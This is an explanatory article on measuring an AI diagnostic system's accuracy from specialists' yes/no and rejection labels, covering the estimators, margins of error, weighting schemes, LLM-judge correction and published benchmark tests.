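A doctor who knows both heart disease and infections could answer the question "Is it one of these two?" *Risk-Consistent Multiclass Learning from Random Label-Subset Membership Queries* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how to use such answers. Each question names m of the K options, and every set of m options must be equally likely to be chosen. The expected share of yeses is m/K, so if the hospital asks about two options out of four, about half the answers should be yes.

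Their main result is an identity for a system's risk, meaning its expected loss. First, for each question, they average the loss the system would incur if each of the named options were the right one. The risk is then m times the mean of these averages in the yes cases, minus (m − 1) times their mean in the no cases. If the loss is one for a wrong answer and zero for a right one, the identity simplifies to a formula for accuracy:

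A = a − [(m − 1)/m] × b

Here a is the share of yes cases in which the named options include the system's answer, and b is the corresponding share of no cases. On its own, a is too high, because the named options may include the system's wrong answer as well as the right one. The second term removes this excess.

Suppose the hospital asks about random pairs in 1,000 cases and gets 500 yeses and 500 noes. The system's answer is in the named pair in 433 of the yes cases and 67 of the no cases, so a is about 86.6 percent and b is about 13.4 percent. Subtracting half of b from a gives an accuracy of about 80 percent. The standard error is about 1.7 points, slightly better than for questions about single options. Feng and colleagues' earlier formula uses only the noes. For right-or-wrong scoring, it counts each no case in which the system's answer is in the named pair as (K − 1)/m mistakes. The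 67 such cases therefore represent about 100 mistakes in 500 cases, which again gives an accuracy of about 80 percent.

The hospital can't use just any combinations its doctors happen to cover. Suppose one doctor covered heart disease and infections, another covered cancer and neurology, and the hospital asked only about those two pairs. A system that confused heart disease with infections, and cancer with neurological disease, would always choose an option from the same pair as the right one. Its answer would be in the named pair in every yes case and in none of the no cases, so the formula would put its accuracy at 100 percent.

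To follow the scheme properly, the hospital would have to ask about all six possible pairs. Three doctors could cover all six if each knew cardiology and a different second field. Exactly one of the four options is right, so a doctor who can tell whether it is in one pair can also tell whether it is among the other two options. But it may be simpler to keep asking about one option at a time and let the same doctor judge two of them, since random routing requires someone competent to judge each option, but not a different person for each.

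When m = 1, each question names a single option, as in ordinary random routing. The second term is then zero, because m − 1 is zero, and the formula uses only the confirmations. In the running example, it gives the 82 percent estimate from the confirmed cases, which is unbiased but ignores 750 answers the hospital has paid for. For a system that is right 80 percent of the time, the standard error would be about 2.5 points, compared with 1.9 if the hospital used both kinds of answer.

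So far, Su and colleagues have tested their method only by training models on simulated answers to image-recognition questions. These models often, but not always, did as well as models trained on the same answers converted to older formats. Naming more options in a question could make training unstable, because the method subtracts one estimate from another and the result can become negative. With one loss function, accuracy on house-number images fell from 86 percent when questions named three of the ten digits to 40 percent when they named seven. Replacing negative values with their absolute values kept accuracy at about 89 percent with seven digits. Su and colleagues leave mistaken answers and non-uniform questions to future work, so a hospital would have little evidence about how the method performs with real doctors.

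### Rules for asking the questions

A computer should pick the specialist at random and record the choice before any staff member looks at the case. If it picks a cardiologist who is away, the question should wait or go to another cardiologist. Sending it to whichever specialist is free would let the hospital's schedule influence which options get ruled out.

For ordinary multiple-choice questions, Yin and colleagues recommend shuffling the options first. A proper shuffle makes every option equally likely to be in each position, so always asking about position B is as good as drawing an option at random. The hospital's test already gets this randomness by drawing specialists at random. Either way, the hospital should record options by name, because "B" may mean cardiology on the specialist's screen and oncology in the list given to the system.

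Specialists shouldn't see the system's answer before they give their own, because it can strongly influence them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent. The review cautions that the AI product was simulated and that these numbers may not carry over to everyday practice.

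The system's reasons should stay hidden too. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions with and without a language model's help. When the model's advice came with a supporting citation, they became more likely to adopt correct recommendations, but their resistance to incorrect ones fell from 92 to 35 percent.

Other evidence suggests a smaller effect. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, found automation bias (accepting a machine's wrong suggestion) "in its purest form" in only about 7 percent of cases. The participants seemed reluctant to accept suggestions, correct or not, that contradicted their first assessment. This is another reason to record that assessment before showing them any suggestions.

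The system's advice would mislead specialists in the cases where it is wrong, and those are the cases the hospital wants to find. This is a reason to withhold the advice, even though the model's assistance raised overall accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 percent in the study of 46 physicians. Suppose the hospital asks specialists about the system's own answers and shows them its reasoning. If they wrongly accept 50 of its 200 mistakes, a system that is right 80 percent of the time will appear to be right 85 percent of the time.

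The hospital can still use the system's answers afterwards to look for oversights. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which labelled texts in several languages, annotators saw a model's output only after making their own initial judgements. In several instances, the model had correctly identified something they had missed. If the hospital does this, it should keep the original answers alongside any revised ones to see how much the revisions changed the estimate. It should also review some cases in which the specialist and the system agreed, because reviewing only disagreements would mostly correct errors that count against the system.

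The form should have separate buttons for "yes", "no" and "unsure", so that nobody has to count hesitation as either answer. If a specialist is unsure, a second specialist in the same field can look at the case, and if that doesn't settle it, the case should stay in the records as unsure. The hospital shouldn't replace the unsure answer by drawing a specialist from another field, because that would leave too few rejections of the most tempting wrong options. "I haven't had time to look" needs its own entry because it gives no information about the case.

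Specialists also shouldn't choose which option to rule out, because they may favour some options over others. In *CLImage*, Wang, Mai and colleagues (2023) showed crowdworkers a picture with four randomly selected labels and asked them to pick any label that was wrong. In one data set, the workers preferred to rule out "airplane" and "automobile", and in another they preferred "pizza" and "torch", which are easier to recognise than "cardigan" or "alp". Across four data sets, between 2.80 and 5.19 percent of the labels they picked were correct for the picture.

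*Embracing Biased Transition Matrices for Complementary-Label Learning with Many Classes* (2026) describes the imbalance in these labels as relatively low, with a ratio of about 1.56, and suggests that people spread their choices more evenly than AI models do. But Wang and colleagues found that the choices also depended on the right answer, which the totals don't show. When a picture showed a vehicle, workers tended to rule out animals. A doctor given the same freedom might rule out the most obviously wrong disease and leave the plausible ones, which would hide many of the system's mistakes. Yin and colleagues warn against asking for the "most plausible wrong option" instead, because that also makes some wrong options more likely to be ruled out than others.

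## Computing a system's accuracy from the labels

The hospital has 250 confirmations, 750 rejections and the AI system's answer to every case. The system's 82 percent score on the confirmed cases needs no correction. It avoided the ruled-out answer in 93 percent of the rejected cases, and that rate needs to be corrected.

### From hits to accuracy

If the system's answer to a rejected case is right, the specialist can't have ruled it out, provided that specialists make no mistakes. If the answer is wrong, it is one of K − 1 wrong options, and random routing gave each of those the same chance of being ruled out. A wrong answer therefore produces a hit with probability 1/(K − 1), which is one in three for the hospital. Since a share 1 − A of the answers is wrong, the expected share of hits is:

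(1 − A)/(K − 1)

The avoidance rate q is one minus the share of hits. Solving for A gives the formula that Yin and colleagues use:

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

With 50 hits in 750 rejections, q is 0.933 and the estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.933 − 2, or 80 percent. Each hit can also be counted as three mistakes, one that the specialist happened to rule out and two that other specialists would have caught. Fifty hits then represent 150 mistakes in 750 cases, an error rate of 20 percent.

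It doesn't matter which mistakes the system makes. A system that always confuses heart disease with infections gets as many hits, on average, as one that makes the same number of mistakes at random, because the draw of specialists doesn't depend on the system's answers.

The correction also multiplies the error due to chance by K − 1. The avoidance rate has a standard error of √[q(1 − q)/n], where n is the number of rejections. Here that is 0.9 percentage points, so the accuracy has a standard error of 2.7 points. One more or one fewer hit would change the estimated accuracy by 0.4 points.

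### The same correction for other kinds of score

Yin and colleagues' formula is a special case of a more general theorem by Ishida and colleagues. The theorem concerns a system's risk, meaning its average penalty, and works for any rule that assigns a penalty to an answer. For each rejected case, the hospital works out what the penalty would be if each of the K options were the right one. It then combines these into an adjusted penalty:

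adjusted penalty = (sum of the penalties for all K options) − (K − 1) × (penalty for the ruled-out option)

The average of the adjusted penalties is an unbiased estimate of the risk. This works because an option that is more likely to be right is less likely to be ruled out. If p is the probability that an option is right for a given case, a rejection rules it out with probability (1 − p)/(K − 1). The proof solves for p in terms of this rejection probability and substitutes the result into the definition of risk.

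In right-or-wrong scoring, the penalty is zero if the system chose the right option and one otherwise. The K penalties, one for each option that could be right, add up to K − 1. If the specialist ruled out the system's answer, the adjusted penalty is (K − 1) − 0, which is three for the hospital. If the specialist ruled out another option, it is (K − 1) − (K − 1), or zero. Fifty penalties of three and 700 of zero average 0.2, the error rate found above.

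The general version is useful when a system gives probabilities instead of a single answer. Suppose it gives cardiology 70 percent and the other three specialties 10 percent each. A common penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the right option, which is largest when the system is confident and wrong. The adjusted penalty is 0.36 if the oncologist rejects the case and 6.19 if the cardiologist does.

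### Estimates below zero

The accuracy estimate can't exceed 100 percent, because the number of hits can't be negative. It falls below zero when the share of hits is greater than 1/(K − 1), the rate expected from a system that is always wrong.

A negative estimate is most likely when there are many options, few rejections and a weak system. Suppose a test has sixteen options and 100 rejections, and the system is right 20 percent of the time. The expected number of hits is about five, and each hit lowers the estimate by 15 points. Five hits give an estimate of 25 percent, six give 10 percent and seven give minus 5 percent. The estimate would be negative in more than a quarter of repetitions.

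The estimator is still unbiased, because these low results balance the ones that are too high. If the hospital replaced every negative result with zero, its estimates would be too high on average. It is better to keep the negative number in any further calculation and report it with its margin of error, which will usually show that the test was too small. If an estimate is several standard errors below zero, however, chance is an unlikely explanation and there may be a problem with the labels.

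Negative values cause more trouble in training. Suppose a model gives four options probabilities of 40, 30, 29 and 1 percent, and a specialist rules out the last one. With the logarithmic penalty, the adjusted penalty is about −5.9, and it would be even lower if the last probability were 0.1 percent. The model can therefore keep lowering its estimated risk by pushing the probabilities of ruled-out options towards zero, without getting better at finding the right ones.

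Ishida and colleagues saw this when they trained a simple model on handwritten digits. The estimated risk fell below zero after about 100 passes through the data. Accuracy on test images peaked at about the same time and then gradually declined. With a more flexible model, the estimated risk went negative much sooner and accuracy dropped sharply.

They split the estimated risk into one part per class and either kept each part from becoming negative or reversed the training step when a part did. These changes improved training but introduced a bias, so they still used the uncorrected formula to choose between trained models. A hospital that only wants to measure a system should also use the uncorrected formula.

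### How many rejections are worth one true label

The square of the standard error is called the *variance*. For an estimate based on n rejections, it is:

variance = (A + K − 2)(1 − A)/n

This variance is the sum of two parts. The first is A(1 − A)/n, the variance the hospital would get from n true labels. The second is (K − 2)(1 − A)/n, which comes from the random choice of which wrong option each specialist was asked about. With two options the second part disappears, because a rejection then identifies the right answer. With four options and 80 percent accuracy, it is 2.5 times as large as the first.

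Dividing the total by the variance for a true label shows how many rejections give the same precision as one true label:

1 + (K − 2)/A

| Options (K) | Accuracy (A) | Rejections per true label | Rejections for a standard error of 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 3.5 | 1,400 |
| 10 | 80% | 11 | 4,400 |
| 16 | 20% | 71 | 28,400 |

In each of these examples, 400 true labels would also give a standard error of 2 points. The last row describes a hard task with a long list of options. Organisations are least likely to have an answer key for this kind of task, and rejections alone will rarely be enough for it.

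The rule depends on the accuracy the hospital is trying to find. Yin and colleagues suggest first estimating it roughly from a small set of true labels. If there are none, a low guess is the cautious choice, because the variance grows as accuracy falls. With three or more options, the variance is at most (K − 2)/n. The hospital could therefore know before seeing any results that 750 rejections would give a standard error of at most 5.2 points.

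Yin and colleagues also note that K − 1 different rejections are equivalent to one true label. For the hospital that means three rejections rather than 3.5, provided all three concern the same case, because they then leave only one possible answer. If the system is wrong on that case, exactly one of the three rejections is a hit, so the mistake is always found. If the system is right, there are no hits.

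With sixteen options and 20 percent accuracy, it takes 15 rejections to match the information in one true label if they rule out different options for the same case, and about 71 if each comes from a different case, as with random routing. Evaluators should therefore not treat several rejections of the same case as independent in the variance formula. Once only one option is left, it is simplest to record it as a true label.

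### Three margins of error

A 95 percent margin shows how far the estimate could reasonably be from the truth, which the standard error of 2.7 points doesn't show by itself. If the hospital repeated the exercise many times, the true accuracy should lie within the margin around the estimate at least 95 percent of the time. Three common methods give very different margins for the estimate from the 750 rejections.

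| Method | 95% margin | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | ±5.4 points | The estimate roughly follows a bell curve |
| Empirical Bernstein bound | ±12 points | Independent labels, and the variation seen in the data |
| Hoeffding bound | ±15 points | Independent labels only |

The normal approximation multiplies the standard error by 1.96. It is accurate when there are plenty of both hits and avoided rejections, but its accuracy isn't guaranteed for a small sample.

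Hoeffding's inequality gives a guarantee at any sample size. Its margin is (K − 1) × √[ln(2/δ)/(2n)], where δ is the accepted risk of failure, here 0.05. This margin is wider than necessary because it ignores how much the results actually vary. It allows for half of the answers being hits, although with four options even a system that was always wrong would average only one hit in three.

The empirical Bernstein bound, to which Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, gave improved constants, uses the variation in the sample. As the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) explains, it first derives a cautious upper limit for the variance from the data, and then uses that limit in an older inequality that requires the variance to be known. Yin and colleagues' version for rejections is:

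(K − 1) × {√[2q(1 − q) ln(4/δ)/(n − 1)] + 7 ln(4/δ)/[3(n − 1)]}

In the hospital's test, the square-root term contributes about 8 points and the rest about 4. The rest shrinks quickly as labels accumulate but is large in small samples. At the hospital's hit rate, Hoeffding's bound is narrower with fewer than about 270 rejections.

Yin and colleagues' theorem uses the smaller of the two bounds, which strictly needs a little more care than they give it. Each bound may fail up to 5 percent of the time, so computing both and keeping the smaller one guarantees only 90 percent coverage. The hospital can avoid the problem by choosing a bound before looking at the results.

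For plain right-or-wrong scoring, an exact binomial interval can do better than either of the two broader bounds. If the labels are independent and correct, the number of hits follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in tosses of a biased coin, and the exact interval holds at any sample size. For 50 hits in 750, it puts the accuracy between about 74 and 85 percent, almost the same as the normal approximation. The broader bounds are more useful for scores that can take many values.

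The choice matters much more in small tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that error bars based on the normal approximation are suitable for benchmarks with thousands of questions, but usually far too narrow for small, specialised ones. Complementary labels make this worse because precision depends on the number of hits, which may be very small. With one hit in 40 rejections, the hospital would estimate an accuracy of 92.5 percent. The normal approximation gives a range from 78 to 107 percent, which is impossible at the top and too optimistic at the bottom. The exact interval runs from about 60 to almost 100 percent.

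### Combining confirmations and rejections

The hospital has two estimates, 82 percent from the confirmations and 80 percent from the rejections. The simplest way to combine them is a weighted average. Ishida and colleagues had already described this for training, with a weight the user sets, while Yin and colleagues calculate the weight.

Their method, *inverse-variance weighting*, gives each estimate a weight in proportion to one divided by its variance, so the more precise estimate counts for more. Among all fixed weights, this choice gives the smallest possible variance for the average. The hospital doesn't know the true variances, so it calculates them from the data:

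- For the confirmations, 0.82 × 0.18/250, or about 0.00059.
- For the rejections, 9 × 0.933 × 0.067/750, or about 0.00075.

The confirmations get a weight of 0.00075/(0.00059 + 0.00075), or 0.56, and the rejections get the remaining 0.44. The combined estimate is 81.1 percent, with a standard error of 1.8 points. The normal approximation gives a 95 percent margin of 3.6 points, compared with 4.8 for the confirmations alone.

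The 250 confirmations get more weight than the 750 rejections because three rejections from different cases are worth slightly less than one true label. Random routing produces about K − 1 rejections for every confirmation, and Yin and colleagues show that at this ratio the best weight for the confirmations is always at least one half. It is close to one half when the system is nearly always right.

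For the hospital, a plain average would have worked almost as well as inverse-variance weighting, with a standard error that also rounds to 1.8 points. In other cases, a plain average can be worse than using the confirmations alone. If there are sixteen options and the system is right 20 percent of the time, random routing of 1,000 cases produces about 62 confirmations and 938 rejections. The estimate from the confirmations alone has a standard error of about 5.1 points. A plain average with the much less precise estimate from the rejections raises the standard error to 6.1. Inverse-variance weighting gives the confirmations a weight of about 0.83 and lowers it to 4.6.

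### The maximum-likelihood estimate

Another method is to ask which accuracy would make the observed counts most probable. This is the *maximum-likelihood* estimate. The hospital has four counts: 205 right and 45 wrong answers among the confirmations, and 700 avoided rejections and 50 hits. For any proposed accuracy A, the logarithm of their joint probability, leaving out constants, is:

205 ln A + 45 ln(1 − A) + 700 ln(A + 2) + 50 ln(1 − A)

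The term A + 2 is the numerator of the avoidance rate, (A + K − 2)/(K − 1), when K = 4. The 45 wrong answers and the 50 hits share the factor ln(1 − A) because in both cases the hospital knows the system made a mistake.

To find the highest point, we set the slope to zero:

205/A − 95/(1 − A) + 700/(A + 2) = 0

Multiplying out the fractions gives a quadratic equation:

1000A² − 305A − 410 = 0

The equation's only solution between zero and one is A = 0.811, or 81.1 percent. The observed counts are more than 100 times as probable at this accuracy as at 75 percent.

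For other tests, let N be the total number of labels, S the number of confirmed cases the system got right, V the number of avoided rejections and M the number of known mistakes (wrong answers among the confirmations plus hits). The equation is then:

NA² + [(K − 2)M + (K − 3)S − V]A − (K − 2)S = 0

The two methods give almost the same result because maximum likelihood also takes a weighted average of the two estimates. The slope of the log-likelihood for each set of labels equals the distance between that set's estimate and A, divided by the variance. Setting the total slope to zero therefore weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance. Inverse-variance weighting calculates the variances using an accuracy of 82 percent for the confirmations and 80 percent for the rejections, while maximum likelihood uses its own result, 81.1 percent, for both. This changes the weight of the confirmations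 from 0.56 to 0.54. Since the estimates are only 2 points apart, the result moves by less than 0.05 points.

Yin and colleagues prove a similar result for large samples. Starting from the confirmations' estimate and taking one step of Newton's method towards the maximum-likelihood estimate gives approximately the same result as inverse-variance weighting. Newton's method is a standard way of solving equations by following the slope.

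They consider inverse-variance weighting more robust than maximum likelihood, which they say needs a more accurate preliminary estimate. But the quadratic needs only the counts and no preliminary estimate, so it is the safer choice in small samples.

### When the weights go wrong

Suppose the hospital has only ten true labels, and the system gets all ten right. A system that is right 80 percent of the time would do this about one time in nine. The estimated variance is 1 × 0/10, or zero, so inverse-variance weighting gives the ten labels all the weight. The combined estimate is 100 percent with a standard error of zero, even if the hospital also has 750 rejections that include 50 hits, and each hit is a proven mistake.

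If there are no hits, the rejections get all the weight instead, and any mistakes among the confirmations disappear from the estimate. If there are no mistakes of either kind, the formula for the weight becomes zero divided by zero.

Maximum likelihood avoids the first problem. With ten right answers, 700 avoided rejections and 50 hits, it gives an accuracy of 80.9 percent. Yin and colleagues also have a version of the weight that uses one preliminary accuracy for both sets:

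w = (A + K − 2)n₁/[A × n₂ + (A + K − 2)n₁]

Here n₁ is the number of true labels and n₂ the number of rejections. Even if the hospital enters the misleading figure of 100 percent, the ten true labels get a weight of only 0.04 and the estimate is 80.8 percent. But if the system had got all ten wrong and the hospital entered zero, this version would also give those labels all the weight. A preliminary figure based on both the true labels and the rejections is safer.

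A milder form of the problem affects every test that calculates its weights from its own results. When a system is right more than half the time, a score on the true labels that is high by chance lowers the estimated variance of that score and gives it more weight. If the hospital's system had scored 78 percent on the confirmations instead of 82, their weight would have been 0.52 instead of 0.56. Scores that are too high by chance therefore count slightly more than scores that are too low, which gives the combined estimate a small bias that shrinks as labels accumulate. Calculating the weight from a separate set of cases removes this bias.

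The dependence also invalidates one of Yin and colleagues' guarantees. Their bound for the combined estimate would give the hospital a margin of about 5.8 points, but the proof requires a weight chosen without looking at the same data. It also requires the true variance, which the hospital can only estimate, so 5.8 points wouldn't be a strict guarantee even with a fixed weight.

The hospital can get a guaranteed margin by deciding in advance to weight the two estimates equally and using the largest variance that any accuracy could produce. The bound then gives a margin of about 8.2 points, whatever the true accuracy is. Yin and colleagues also have a bound that holds for any weight, including one calculated from the same data, but its margin is about 12 points. They also suggest splitting the sample or choosing the weight from a short list. The normal approximation is good enough for everyday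 reporting on a test of this size, and these guarantees matter mainly when a decision depends on a worst case.

None of these methods helps if the true labels and the complementary labels come from different kinds of cases. Random routing avoids this, but a hospital short of true labels may be tempted to add old cases with known diagnoses, which are probably easier.

Suppose the hospital uses 250 of these easy cases in place of its confirmations, and the system is right on 95 percent of them but only 80 percent of the others. Scores near 100 percent have a small variance, so the easy cases get a weight of 0.80 and the combined estimate is about 92 percent. The standard error falls to 1.2 points, which makes the estimate look more precise even though it is less accurate.

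Yin and colleagues recommend weighting each group of cases separately to handle such differences. For example, if easy cases make up 40 percent of the hospital's work, and the system is right on 95 percent of them and 75 percent of the hard ones, its overall accuracy is 0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 75, or 83 percent. These weights come from the hospital's workload, not the precision of each estimate.

### Prediction-powered inference

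Evaluators can also combine confirmed cases with guesses from an AI model. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) sets out a general method for doing this with a few true labels and many predictions. The method builds on older work on sample surveys, and researchers now use it to correct AI models that grade other models' answers.

Suppose the hospital uses a second AI system, the judge, to check whether the first system's answer to each case is right. The judge approves 660 of the answers to the 750 unconfirmed cases, or 88 percent. It also approves 225 of the answers to the 250 confirmed cases, or 90 percent, but only 82 percent of those 250 answers are right. The judge's approval rate on the confirmed cases is therefore 8 points too high. Subtracting 8 points from 88 percent gives an estimated accuracy of 80 percent.

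In general, the estimate is the judge's average score on the cases without true labels, minus its average error on the cases with them. This estimate is unbiased even if the judge is poor, as long as the labelled cases are a fair sample and nobody used them to train the judge.

The precision does depend on the judge. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the exact variance for right-or-wrong labels:

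p(1 − p)/N + (d − b²)/n

Here p is the share of answers the judge approves, d is how often its verdict is wrong, b is the average amount by which its verdicts exceed the true labels, N is the number of cases without true labels and n is the number with them. Suppose the judge approved 25 wrong answers and rejected 5 right ones among the 250 confirmed cases, so d is 0.12. The standard error is then 2.4 points, no better than using the confirmed cases alone.

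If a judge erred in only 4 percent of the confirmed cases, approving nine wrong answers and rejecting one right answer, using its verdicts would reduce the standard error to 1.8 points. The hospital got the same precision by adding 750 specialist rejections, but the judge would probably cost far less.

A poor judge can even make the result less precise. *PPI++* (2023) corrects this by giving the judge's verdicts an adjustable weight between zero and one. In the example with the poor judge, a weight of about one half would reduce the standard error from 2.4 to about 2.2 points.

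More verdicts from the judge can reduce the standard error only so far. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which adapts the method to search rankings, notes that each extra judged example reduces the variance without adding bias. But the second part of the formula depends only on the cases with true labels. Even with unlimited verdicts, the hospital's standard error would be about 1.2 points with the better judge and about 2.1 with the poorer one.

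Prediction-powered inference uses true labels to measure the judge's bias, so the hospital can't begin without some. With complementary labels, the hospital knows the size of the correction in advance because it drew the specialists at random, so it can produce an estimate from their rejections alone. That estimate depends on the specialists being right and the draw being fair, while prediction-powered inference makes no assumption about how the judge goes wrong.

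The hospital can also combine the two methods. If it scores each avoided rejection as 1 and each hit as −2, the average score is an unbiased estimate of accuracy, so these scores can replace true labels when it measures the judge's bias. If it has no confirmations, 750 rejections and another 5,000 cases that only the better judge has assessed, adding the judge would reduce the standard error from 2.7 to about 2.5 percentage points. The gain is small because most of the remaining error comes from which specialist the hospital happened to ask, and the judge can't reduce that.

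## What the published tests show

Yin and colleagues tested these formulas on multiple-choice benchmarks with answer keys. They simulated every rejection from those keys, and no specialist took part. The tests therefore show how the estimates behave when every rejection is correct and the draw is perfectly random.

### Four benchmarks with known answers

MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning across many subjects, and the researchers kept only its 9,795 questions with ten options. MedQA has four-option questions from American medical licensing exams. The researchers used an extended, 546-question version of GPQA, a set of science questions that experts found hard even in their own fields. They also turned 11,751 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, into questions with five options.

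GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, answered the first three sets. In a trial run, it got nearly all the mathematics right, which would have left little difference between the estimates, and its output format caused problems. The researchers therefore gave the mathematics to another small model, GPT-4.1-nano, once with instructions to reason step by step and once without.

Each test estimated the model's accuracy from a sample of 300 true labels and, separately, from a sample of 300 rejections (120 of each for GPQA). A third estimate used inverse-variance weighting to combine the true labels with a larger set of rejections, K − 1 for every true label. For comparison, the model was also scored on the whole benchmark. The table shows averages over three runs, in percent.

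| Test | Options | Whole benchmark | True labels | Equal number of rejections | Weighted mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 78.0 | 78.3 | 77.0 | 78.0 |
| MedQA | 4 | 92.7 | 92.9 | 92.7 | 91.9 |
| GPQA | 4 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 59.2 | 65.1 |
| MATH | 5 | 44.2 | 47.6 | 48.4 | 44.9 |
| MATH, step by step | 5 | 83.9 | 84.9 | 80.4 | 83.9 |

On average, estimates from the true labels missed the whole-benchmark accuracy by 1.92 points, those from the rejections by 1.80 and those from the mixture by 1.42. The 300 rejections did about as well as the 300 true labels only by luck. Judging by the standard errors, an average of three independent runs should miss by about 3.0 points with the rejections, 1.2 with the true labels and 0.9 with the mixture. A single run should miss by about 5.2 points with the rejections, 2.1 with the true labels and 1.6 with the mixture.

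On MMLU-Pro, the average standard error, which Yin and colleagues call the within-run standard deviation, was 7.95 points with 300 rejections and 2.38 with 300 true labels. With ten options and 300 rejections, each hit lowers the estimate by three points. The reported average and spread are possible only if the three runs had 3, 9 and 11 hits, giving estimates of 91, 73 and 67 percent. Their average is within a point of the true accuracy, but an evaluator with one set of labels would have had only one of these estimates.

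The mixture also used far more labels. On MMLU-Pro, it added 2,700 rejections to the 300 true labels, which reduced the standard error from 2.38 to 1.79 points. About 240 more true labels would have reduced it by the same amount. Maximum likelihood gave estimates within about 0.2 points of those from inverse-variance weighting in every test.

The mathematics results confirm that rejections are more useful when the model is better. Asking the model to reason step by step raised its accuracy from 44 to 84 percent, and the standard error from 300 rejections fell from 7.7 to 5.0 points.

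Yin and colleagues also checked when the weights matter by combining 300 true labels from MedQA with 300 to 6,000 rejections. With about 900 rejections, a plain average was nearly as good as the best weights. With 6,000, the formulas give a standard error of about 0.6 points for the best weights and 0.8 for a plain average. At that point the plain average is worse than using the rejections alone, because it still gives half the weight to the 300 true labels.

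### The miss on GPQA, and the limits of three runs

On GPQA the mixture missed the whole-benchmark accuracy by 5.6 points, more than the true labels alone did. All three sets of true labels gave estimates above the benchmark figure, averaging 64.2 percent. Estimates from the larger set of rejections averaged about 66.4 percent, calculated from the published plain average of the two estimates. Combining two estimates reduces the error when one is too high and the other too low, but here both were too high.

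A single run could easily miss the whole-benchmark score by 5.6 points, since its standard error was 3.3. An average of three independent runs should miss by 5.6 points or more in fewer than one case in a hundred. Yin and colleagues caution that the whole-benchmark score is only a reference, especially on GPQA, which has few questions. The gap may have arisen because the model did unusually badly when they scored the whole set, or because the three runs shared much of their data.

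Another experiment has the same problem. The researchers calculated how many rejections would match the precision of the true labels, about 3,400 on MMLU-Pro and 950 on MedQA, and used that many. The resulting estimates were off by 2.83 points on average, more than those of any other method in the comparison. The expected error would be about 1.3 points if the three runs were independent and about 2.2 if they largely repeated one another, so overlap between runs could explain most of the difference between the expected and observed errors.

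The standard errors in this experiment were close to those of the true labels, at 2.51 and 2.38 points on MMLU-Pro. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the published standard errors match the variance formula's output for each run's results, so they would agree with the formula even if it were wrong.

The spread between runs is a more independent check, but three runs are too few to make it a strict one. Even if the formula is right, the spread of three results will often be between a sixth of the standard error and almost twice the standard error. With equal numbers of rejections, the spread was 12.5 points on MMLU-Pro, against a standard error of 7.95, and 3.8 points on GPQA, against a standard error of 9.42. Both spreads are within that range.

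More runs would have taken little extra computation, because once a model has answered every question, a program can draw new rejections from the answer key thousands of times without running the model again. Averaging the results would show very precisely whether the estimate is unbiased. The main reason to believe that it is unbiased is currently the proof, and the experiments are roughly consistent with it.

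### Sixteen industries and five disease groups

In most of these benchmarks, the options don't correspond to specialists' fields, so Yin and colleagues added two tests that look more like the hospital's.

The first uses Japanese companies' annual reports. *EDINET-Bench* (2025) collected ten years of these reports from Japan's electronic disclosure system and labelled them automatically for tasks such as detecting accounting fraud and naming a company's industry. Yin and colleagues used the industry task, which has 16 options, because financial analysts often specialise in one industry. They started with the 496 reports in the original set and then used the published code to build a larger set of 3,269.

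In the second test, Medical Abstracts, a model sorts summaries of medical papers into five disease groups. This is very different from diagnosing a patient with a puzzling illness, and one doctor could probably sort many of the summaries without help. But the groups do divide medicine roughly the way specialists do.

Yin and colleagues write that they split each item into one true label and K − 1 rejections, which sounds as if every company report produced 16 labels. Their standard errors imply that each report produced only one. With the true labels, the model's estimated accuracy on the smaller set was 19.35 percent and the standard error was 7.13 points. Rearranging the variance formula gives the number of true labels:

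0.1935 × 0.8065 / 0.0713² ≈ 31

With the rejections, the estimated accuracy was 10.75 percent and the standard error was 16.46 points. The corresponding calculation is:

(0.1075 + 14) × 0.8925 / 0.1646² ≈ 465

The two numbers add up to 496, the number of reports. They also match the ratio that random routing would produce with 16 options, one confirmation for every 15 rejections.

The table shows the results for all three sets. The label counts come from the same calculation and are approximate for the two larger sets. Standard errors are in brackets.

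| Test | True labels | Rejections | Estimate from true labels | Estimate from rejections | Weighted mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company reports, original | 31 | 465 | 19.4% (7.1) | 10.8% (16.5) | 18.0% (6.5) |
| Company reports, extended | 203 | 3,045 | 21.7% (2.9) | 26.6% (5.9) | 22.6% (2.6) |
| Medical Abstracts | 2,250 | 9,000 | 70.4% (1.0) | 68.8% (1.1) | 69.7% (0.7) |

The rejections from the original company reports are almost no help in estimating the model's accuracy. They give an estimate of 10.75 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about −22 to 43 percent. The model could therefore be always wrong, guessing at random or right four times in ten.

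A model that was always wrong would produce 31 hits in 465 rejections on average, and one that guessed would produce 29. The published average and spread imply that the three runs had 25, 28 and 30 hits, which give accuracy estimates of about 19, 10 and 3 percent. Five more hits therefore moved the estimate from clearly better than guessing to worse than guessing.

In the mixture, the 465 rejections helped only about as much as six extra true labels would have. An evaluator with this task would do better to collect a few more true labels, if anyone could supply them.

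On the extended set of reports, the true labels show that the model did better than guessing, and adding the rejections lowers the standard error from 2.9 to 2.6 points. But the 3,045 rejections added only as much precision as about 50 more true labels would have. At that rate, a rejection would be worth buying only if it cost less than about a sixtieth as much as a true label.

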